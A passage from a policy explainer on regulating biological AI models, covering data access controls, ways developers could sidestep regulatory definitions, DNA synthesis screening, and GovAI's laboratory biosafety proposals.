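Delay is the burden researchers are likely to notice most. Bloomfield and colleagues describe how the US National Institutes of Health committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide on a request, with little chance of appeal. They want their own system to guarantee a quick decision and an independent appeal, and they want Congress to pay for the secure computing facilities, which small laboratories could not afford.

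An outbreak would be the hardest test of data controls. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), an essay by a writer at the University of Virginia, examines what the proposed levels would have meant in early 2020. The genome of a new human coronavirus would start at level 1, and measurements of how its mutations affect transmission would be at a higher level. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. But an official would have to decide that the outbreak was significant, and scientists need the data most in the weeks before that is clear. An automatic exemption for newly discovered outbreaks would be safer than one that requires an official's decision.

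Congress is meanwhile trying to make more biological data available. *Congress Takes Steps to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource*, from the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), describes several bills, including one to sequence the genomes of animals, plants, fungi and microbes on public land. Nearly all of that data would be at level 0, so the bill conflicts less with data controls than it might seem to.

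### Choosing a label to stay outside the rules

Companies sometimes change a product just enough to escape a definition. Wang and colleagues give the example of the EU's law on genetically modified crops, which targeted one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers switched to causing random mutations with chemicals or radiation. The resulting crops may carry similar or greater risks. The legal scholar Dan Burk calls such products "perverse innovations".

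Most of the definitions above invite something similar:

- **Modality list.** A company could add a chat function to a protein model and call it a general assistant.
- **Breadth.** It could release five single-purpose models in place of one broad model.
- **Compute.** It could distil a small model from a large one that it never releases.
- **Sensitive data.** It could train on viral sequences without the measurements that would put them at a higher level.
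- **Large developer.** It could move its science models to a small subsidiary, unless the law counts affiliated companies together, as California's does.

Developers of biological models have had little reason to do any of this so far, because few binding rules apply to them. The names they use now mostly reflect scientific habit or marketing. That could change once a model's name determines whether it needs months of testing.

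A drafter can make the rules harder to avoid by treating models that a company develops or sells together as a single model, and by counting the compute and data of any parent model. The regulator also needs some power to update the definition. *AI and biosecurity* recommends "sufficient, although not unlimited" flexibility, partly because systems that run laboratory experiments may one day need evaluation even if nobody trained them on biological data. Flexibility needs a limit because a small laboratory cannot plan a project around a definition that may change before the project ends.

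### Acting outside the model

Turning a design into a living pathogen takes the same physical steps whichever model produced the design. Wang and colleagues recommend mapping this "risk chain" and asking where existing barriers, such as the need for materials, equipment and skill, still hold. Controls at those points do not depend on classifying the model correctly.

DNA synthesis is the most obvious point at which to apply controls. Under a US policy of 5 November 2026, anyone who receives federal funding for life-science research may buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must check both the customer and the sequence. The Congressional Research Service notes that these duties fall on suppliers and customers, not necessarily on the developers of AI models.

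The policy does not bind privately funded buyers. In June 2026, researchers, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in the open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, carried by the magazine GEN. A national law would still not cover suppliers in other countries.

Better models could also make screening less reliable. Screening software has largely compared orders with known hazardous sequences, so it may not recognise a new sequence with a similar function. The US standards agency, NIST, has warned that AI could design sequences of concern that current tools cannot detect. *AI and biosecurity* therefore supports a review of advanced biological models before release, in addition to compulsory screening. Doing both makes sense because screening would be weakest against the new designs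 that make biological models worrying.

GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* (August 2026) argues that policymakers have concentrated on deliberate attacks and paid too little attention to laboratory accidents. AI is helping more people attempt advanced biological work, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories that mean no harm but lack safety training. Even if each experiment were as safe as before, more experiments would mean more accidents.

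GovAI proposes four priorities:

- safety certification as a condition of access to high-risk AI models and other controlled tools
- a central register of accidents and near misses that involve AI
- attention to laboratory safety by insurers, funders and investors
- containment standards for automated laboratories, including conditions under which an experiment must stop for review.

Some of these would also hinder deliberate misuse by making work outside normal procedures easier to notice. But a government weapons programme or a skilled group with its own laboratory could ignore them, and GovAI describes biosafety as a foundation for other measures, not a substitute for them. A regulator could not use laboratory rules or DNA screening to find out what a new model can do before its developer releases the weights.

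They also don't remove the need for a definition. GovAI's first priority applies to models with "sufficiently high-risk biological capabilities", so someone would still have to decide which models have them.
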